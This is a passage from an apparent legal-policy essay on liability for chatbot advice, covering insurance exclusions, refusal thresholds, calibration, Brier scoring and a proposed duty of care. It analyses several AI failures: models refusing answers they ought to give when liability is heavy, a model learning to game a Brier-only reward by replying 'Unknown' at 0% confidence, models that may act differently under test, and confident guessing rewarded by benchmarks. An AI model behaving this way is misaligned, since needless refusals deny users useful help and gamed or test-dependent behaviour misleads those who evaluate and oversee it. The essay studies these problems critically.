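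The evidence on auditors is weaker. Goldberg reports that the number of insurers covering accounting firms outside the eight largest fell from twelve to three in five years during the 1980s. Some accountants chose to work without insurance. Wider liability may have contributed, but the figure comes from a 1986 press report, so the fall probably began before New Jersey widened auditors' duty in 1983. Accountants also faced claims under securities laws. Goldberg cites a study of lawsuits against the fifteen largest firms between 1960 and 1985 that found no dramatic increase in the 1980s.

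A shortage of insurance does not show that audits became scarcer or more accurate. *Negligent Accounting and the Limits of Instrumental Tort Reform* concluded that supporters of a wider duty had not made a convincing case, and that the economics might be too complicated to ever make one. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about AI from either side.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

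Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for faults in its model. Ramakrishnan explains that test results may help claimants prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew about the danger. Proof that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the claimant. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to test. But American regulators can make chemical companies and carmakers test or report on their products, and Ramakrishnan notes that AI developers face no comparable system.

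The incentive not to test is strongest for faults that are hard to fix. A test that reveals an outdated tax threshold does little harm to the developer, who can correct the figure the same day. If tests show that the model sometimes reassures people who are having heart attacks, and the developer cannot reliably prevent this, it must either withdraw those answers or keep giving them with proof of the danger in its files.

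Negligence law also encourages testing, since a developer that tested properly can use its records to show that it took care. Ramakrishnan points out that this helps a company's lawyers argue for more testing, an argument they would not have under strict liability. Lawsuits can also uncover faults that a company missed or hid. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that people suing carmakers had directly helped to start some recalls.

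Strict liability would not remove the problem, because claimants would still need to prove what caused their injury, and evidence of wrongdoing could still increase the damages. It might even encourage a developer to publish its model for anyone to download, because answers from a copy on somebody else's computer are harder to trace. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the service's records can help show which model gave the harmful answer.

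Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order extra damages against a developer that failed to look for harmful incidents, report them, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, legislatures could also make the developer's directors personally liable for not hiring such investigators. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they would apply only after somebody had been harmed and won a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that governments must also require developers to investigate risks in advance and give independent experts the power to check their work.

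### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make a duty of care easier for developers to bear. Goldberg points out that an insurer has its own reason to watch how carefully its customers work, because it pays for their mistakes. For example, an insurer could charge a developer less if it tested its model's medical answers, or refuse to cover answers about drug doses until the developer had tested them.

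Insurers have recently been moving away from this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk's definition includes any trained system that can "create content or responses", which plainly includes chatbots. The insurer Berkley has introduced its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

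In July a lawyer who handles insurance disputes said that insurers were submitting more requests to state regulators to use the Verisk wording, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick explains that older policies often covered AI risks without mentioning them, and that insurers now prefer to cover or exclude them explicitly, and more often exclude them.

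The Verisk exclusion applies to general liability policies, which many ordinary businesses buy. It could leave a pharmacy without cover if its chatbot gave dangerous advice about a drug. The exclusion matters less for losses like the decorator's, because claims over purely financial harm from faulty software usually fall under separate policies for professional or technology errors. Businesses that lose cover may ask developers to agree to pay claims over a chatbot's advice, or may stop offering advice through chatbots.

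The exclusions are some evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to predict, but they do not prove that those losses are uninsurable. Insurers may want to sell the cover separately once they have more data. The startup Testudo already offers insurance for generative AI risks, according to S&P Global.

Without enough insurance, a developer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three levels of safety spending. The last two columns show that spending plus expected losses, first for society and then for the developer, which must pay for any disaster but can lose no more than it owns.

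| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the developer to spend $200 million on care, but under strict liability the company minimizes its own expected costs by spending $10 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, because it can escape liability by taking enough care. That works if courts consider $50 million enough, since spending only $10 million would leave the company with a total expected cost of $60 million. But if courts required the full $200 million, the company would still save money by spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy.

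## How liability affects honesty and calibration

A developer can also reduce the risk of legal claims without making its model more accurate, by training it to refuse more questions or to sound less sure of its answers. Some of these changes help users, and others only protect the company. Telling them apart requires exact definitions of honesty and calibration.

### Honest but wrong, calibrated but misleading

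Honesty means saying what one's evidence supports. A model's evidence is what it learned in training, what it finds in a search and what the user typed. If that evidence makes an answer 70% likely to be right, an honest model presents the answer as likely but far from certain.

A model is calibrated if, across many answers, the share that are right at each level of confidence equals the confidence stated. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Few chatbots state percentages, but a plain "no" conveys near-certainty and "probably not" conveys less, so the confidence their wording conveys can be compared with their accuracy in the same way.

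A model can be calibrated without being honest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gives a 90% probability to each of ten statements, of which nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated on these statements, but the evidence did not support 90% for any of them. It slightly understates how likely the nine true statements are and badly misleads people about the false one, which may be the statement that matters most.

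A model can also be honest without being calibrated. Suppose its training text repeats an old sales tax threshold thousands of times and mentions the new one twice. That evidence supports the old figure, so a confident answer is honest. But if the model sounds certain about every recently changed rule and is right about only 60% of them, it is badly calibrated. The decorator probably got this kind of wrong answer. Making the model more honest would not have helped her, but checking it against current tax rules would have.

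### When is an answer worth giving?

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. The developer gains b if it is right, perhaps because the user keeps subscribing, and pays L in liability if it is wrong. A refusal earns nothing and costs nothing. On average, answering earns the developer pb − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (b + L)

Society's calculation uses the whole benefit of a right answer, B, and the whole harm of a wrong one, H, no matter who enjoys the benefit or suffers the harm. By the same steps, the model should answer when

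p > H / (B + H)

If B is $1 and H is $9, the socially right threshold is 0.9. Suppose the developer collects only 10 cents of each dollar of benefit and users keep the rest. Its own threshold then depends on how much liability it faces.

| Developer's gain (b) | Liability (L) | Developer's threshold | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0 | 0 | Answers everything, including wild guesses |
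| $0.10 | $9 | 0.989 | Refuses many questions it should answer |
| $0.10 | $0.90 | 0.9 | Answers when it should |

With full liability, the model refuses to give an answer that is 95% likely to be right. That answer would be worth 50 cents to society on average, but it would cost the developer 35.5 cents. Wrong answers can lead to lawsuits, but nobody is likely to sue over a needless refusal, because courts rarely make people pay for declining to give advice.

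When liability is 90 cents, the developer receives a tenth of the benefit and pays for a tenth of the harm, so it weighs them in the right proportion. This could happen by accident if only one harmed user in ten made a claim.

The same accident leaves the developer with too little reason to improve its model. Suppose that testing would raise accuracy on a million answers from 92% to 97%. Each of the 50,000 corrected answers is worth $10 to society, the $1 gained plus the $9 of harm avoided, so the testing is worth $500,000. The developer gains only $1 from each, or $50,000, and would skip tests that cost $100,000. Even full liability might not lead the developer to run the tests, because at 97% the answers would still fall short of the 98.9% threshold and the developer would do better to have the model refuse.

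Negligence law could, in theory, avoid this dilemma. Suppose the developer pays $9 for a wrong answer only if the answer had less than a 90% chance of being right when the model gave it. An answer with a 95% chance then carries no liability, so the developer is willing to provide it. An answer with an 85% chance would, on average, earn the developer 8.5 cents and cost it $1.35, so the model declines. The developer's small share of the benefit no longer distorts the decision. But a court can apply this rule only if it can determine how likely the answer was to be right.

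The threshold also depends on the content of the answer. In the symptom case, suppose correct reassurance saves a $2,000 trip to hospital and false reassurance does $500,000 of harm. The threshold is then 500,000/502,000, or 99.6%. If 2% of people who describe such symptoms are having a heart attack, a reply of "indigestion" can be right at most 98% of the time, which is below the threshold. The better reply is to tell the man to go to hospital, since he might stay at home if the model refuses to discuss his pain.

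### Tests that reward guessing

The tests developers use to compare models already set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help the score, so developers who compete for high scores end up with models that guess.

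The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and 0.9 means nine points. The arithmetic is the same as for the liability figures above, where a $1 benefit and a $9 harm also gave a threshold of 0.9.

The researchers' account of where errors come from also matters to the law. The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate text, which works poorly for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It may make similar errors about obscure local tax rules. But they deny that a finished model must invent answers, because its developer can train it to say that it doesn't know. That weakens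 the argument, which Lidsky and Daves make for defamation, that the law should allow for unavoidable errors, since a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for the public, acknowledges that ChatGPT invents answers and that standard training rewards guessing. A claimant could quote it to show that the company knew about the problem. The company could reply that a careful developer studies such problems and publishes remedies.

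In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy by giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions stated a higher penalty for errors, the models declined to answer more often, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

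One simple precaution is to have the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. In the same study, this reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors would count, versions of this precaution improved the score at every penalty. The results show that a developer can reject a useful safeguard because of how it scores answers. They do not show how overconfident today's chatbots are about tax or chest pain, because newer models have replaced these four and the test used trivia questions rather than requests for advice.

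Liability could change how developers score a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues thought that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect its real-world harm, but considered this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the product and the user. Courts measure this harm for each claimant, and a developer could use damages awards to set a higher penalty for errors about drug doses than for errors about film stars. Adjusting penalties this way may be slow, since *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a model trained with one fixed penalty generally needs retraining when the harm from errors changes. The paper offers a training method that gives developers finer control over the confidence target.

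Other pressures encourage confident answers instead. The people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). If customers share that preference, a confident tone earns developers money even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

### Paying for errors and excusing hedges

Making developers pay for false answers does not by itself reward them for stating the right level of confidence. Suppose a developer pays $9 for every wrong answer, regardless of how sure the model sounded. An answer that is 70% likely to be right costs $2.70 on average whether the model calls it likely or certain. If users prefer answers that sound certain, the developer will make the model sound certain.

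A user has a claim only if they relied on the model's answer. Fewer people act on an answer that sounds doubtful, so expressing doubt reduces the developer's liability whether or not the doubt is justified. A developer that wanted only to avoid claims would have the model describe an answer that is 70% likely to be correct as 40% likely.

If a court excused any wrong answer that came with a hedge, the easiest way for developers to avoid liability would be to hedge every answer. Users would see "this may be wrong" above answers that were 99.9% likely to be right and above answers that were only 60% likely to be right, so the warning wouldn't help them decide which to check. Evans and colleagues warned of this in 2021 and compared such caveats to the terms of service that nearly everybody ignores. They expected developers to limit the caveats because constant ones irritate users.

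Figures on medical answers give mixed support to the idea that developers hedge everything for fear of legal claims. Sharma and colleagues found that statements such as "I am not a doctor" had almost disappeared by 2025, which counts against this idea. Reis and colleagues found that 97% of answers to patients' questions recommended seeing a professional, which fits it better. Neither figure measures calibration, and if a model recommends a doctor in nearly every answer, patients can learn little from the recommendation about how serious their symptoms are.

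*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model might write several paragraphs of sound legal argument and then invent a case to support the next point. A lawyer who checked only the opening would wrongly trust the rest. This shows why one warning at the top of a document is a poor substitute for expressing doubt about a claim where the evidence for it is missing. The example comes from a much simplified mathematical model, so it does not show how often this happens.

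In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to forbid people from using its services for personalised advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. Karan Singhal, who led its health work, said that the model's behaviour had not changed. Such a rule shifts responsibility to users without changing the model's answers. But less than a year later, the company was inviting Americans to connect their medical records.

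None of these studies tested whether liability, or the fear of it, changed what models say. Researchers could test this by comparing places with different laws. For example, they could ask the same chatbots the same questions about depression from Illinois, which bans AI therapy, and from a neighbouring state, then count the refusals and hedges in each.

### Rewarding the right amount of doubt

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to penalize both false certainty and needless doubt in forecasts. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on the stated confidence and the outcome. It is "proper" if a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by stating the true probability, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains for language models.

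The best-known example is the Brier score. Write the stated confidence as c, and count the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the square of the difference between the two. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalties are:

- 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if the model states 70%;
- 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if it states 90%;
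- 0.7 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25 if it states 50%.

The average penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct and c is its stated confidence. Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. Overstating confidence by 20 points raises the penalty as much as understating it by 20 points.

The Brier score also penalizes the dishonest system that Evans and colleagues described, which would pass a test of calibration alone. A system that gives 90% to nine obvious truths and one obvious falsehood receives an average penalty of 0.09, whereas an honest system that gave 100% to the truths and 0% to the falsehood would score zero.

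A stated confidence is useful because people have different amounts at stake. Someone settling a bet may be content with 60%, while the decorator, with $9,000 at risk, needs much more. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the minimum confidence users require is spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging the rewards and penalties over all users gives a reward for being right minus the Brier score.

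The reward for being right is essential. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model learned to give useless replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. Because the researchers counted these replies as wrong, 0% was exactly the right confidence and earned no penalty.

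Adding one point for a right answer solved the problem, but only if the Brier penalty was not too heavy. When the researchers doubled the penalty, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success scored −0.08 points on average, so giving up scored higher. On a set of reading questions with some of the sources missing, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21% to just under 10% with the doubled penalty, but stayed at about 20% with the ordinary one. A legal rule that punished overconfidence and gave no credit for useful answers would risk the same result on a larger scale.

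Damages compensate a claimant for a loss, so courts cannot base them on a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates. An insurer, however, could grade a sample of answers from a developer's model every few months and base the premium partly on the score. This would reward accurate statements of doubt even on subjects where nobody sues.

### The "negligent falsehood"

Evans and colleagues tried to turn these ideas into a standard about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They called a statement a negligent falsehood if it was "unacceptably likely to be false" and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Their co-author Peter Wills later wrote about the duty of care for chatbots.

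They decided against making honesty the main standard for two reasons. First, nobody can reliably establish what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. Second, a rule against contradicting one's own beliefs can reward false beliefs. A company that profits from a wrong answer could leave its model misinformed, and the model would then repeat the error honestly. The developer in the tax case would pass an honesty test because it had never updated the model.

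Evans and colleagues would decide whether a system could have recognised a likely falsehood by comparing it with other systems built for similar purposes. They would not judge it by its own capabilities, since that would reward companies for releasing weak systems. In the tax case, an expert could put the decorator's question to several rival models of the same date. If most of them gave the new threshold or asked for her turnover, the developer would struggle to argue that the error was unavoidable.

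Comparing one developer's system with others fails when every developer has made the same mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then build their own benchmark system. In negligence law, courts can similarly set a standard higher than industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios, although the industry had no custom of carrying them.

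The proposal differs from a duty of care because a statement can count as a negligent falsehood even if it harms nobody. Evans and colleagues thought it too expensive to trace the harm from each statement, and expected that many deceived people would never find out. They wanted specialised bodies to certify systems before release and judge complaints afterwards, with standards that rose as the technology improved. That would deal with the small, scattered losses that seldom reach a court, but it would not compensate the decorator unless a right to damages were added.

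### A duty judged over many answers

A court could borrow from this work without creating a new institution. It would ask whether the developer took reasonable care that the model's answers on a subject, taken together, were not wrong too often and did not convey more confidence than their accuracy justified. The court would use the false answer to establish that the problem had harmed the claimant, and the test results to decide whether the developer had been careless. This fits the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that courts should examine decisions about design and testing.

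The decorator would have a strong case. She received a plain "no", and tests would have shown that such answers were often wrong for recently changed rules. She could also explain that a more candid answer would have helped, since a stated 5% chance of error would have given her good reason to look up the rule.

#### Proof

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an audit that doesn't require a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The tester tells the model to answer only above a given level of confidence, then compares accuracy and errors at different levels. On a common subject, a tester can collect enough answers for a useful estimate. If a model is calibrated and gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, the share that are right will usually fall within two percentage points of 90%. With only 50 answers, the margin is about eight points, so an audit reveals little about rare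 questions.

The outcome of a case can depend on which questions are used to measure calibration. Suppose a model gives 10,000 tax answers with 95% confidence and 9,500 are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But if 1,000 of the questions concerned recently changed rules and the model got 400 of those wrong, a claimant who asked about one of those rules was in a group with a 40% error rate. The developer will want the model judged on all tax questions, while the claimant will want it judged on the narrowest group that contains her question. A sensible court would choose the groups that a careful developer would have tested separately, such as questions about rules that change every year.

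Test questions must also resemble what people really ask. Evans and colleagues recommend checking some real conversations after release, with users' consent, because a system may behave differently in a test. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a standard of care for AI agents that includes "epistemic transparency" and detailed logs, and would make the log of an interaction the main evidence of what went wrong. A claimant would need the tests as well as the log, because the log can show that the decorator received a flat no but not how often such answers are wrong.

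#### Gaming

Developers may try to manipulate any measure they are judged on. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer judged on its overall error rate could have the model add dozens of obvious truths to its answers. A developer judged on calibration could find that its model gets about 80% of questions right and have it state 80% confidence every time. If the model could have separated the half of questions it gets right 95% of the time from the half it gets right 65% of the time, users lose the information they most need. The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes this, since stating 80% every time scores 0.16 and stating 95% or 65% as appropriate averages about 0.14. A developer might also have the model refuse every hard question, so a court or auditor would have to count unnecessary refusals as well as errors.

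Some harmful answers would pass an accuracy test. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that a model's output can be fluent, persuasive and suited to its context but still convey distortions that ordinary accuracy checks miss. A true statement about indigestion, for example, could still keep the man in the symptom case at home. Tests of medical advice should therefore grade answers by what a reasonable patient would do after reading them.

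If a duty based on test results discouraged developers from testing, a court could treat failing to test a model on a common and dangerous subject as careless in itself.

#### The person who is harmed anyway

A perfectly calibrated model that gives a million answers with 90% confidence gets 100,000 of them wrong. Under this duty, the people who receive those wrong answers get no compensation if the developer took reasonable care. Negligence law treats a careful surgeon's patients the same way when an operation fails, but a patient normally hears about the risk and agrees to it first. The comparison is fair to a chatbot's user only if the answer conveyed the risk clearly enough for the user to decide whether to take it.

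Compensating everyone who receives a wrong answer would be kinder to them, but it would bring back the 98.9% threshold and the refusals that go with it. Those refusals also harm people, though the people harmed are harder to identify. For a tax question, an honest warning without compensation seems defensible, because the user can look up the rule or pay an accountant. It is harder to defend for the man with chest pain, who may be too frightened and unwell to judge what a 5% risk means. The developer should set the threshold for reassuring him according to what he could lose.

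The bargain fails completely for the cyclist. If the chatbot had told the driver it was 90% sure he could drive safely, it might have been honest and well calibrated, and he could have chosen to take the risk, but she had no say in it. When a wrong answer endangers people outside the conversation, H must include the harm to them, and being honest with the user should not excuse an answer that was too risky to give.
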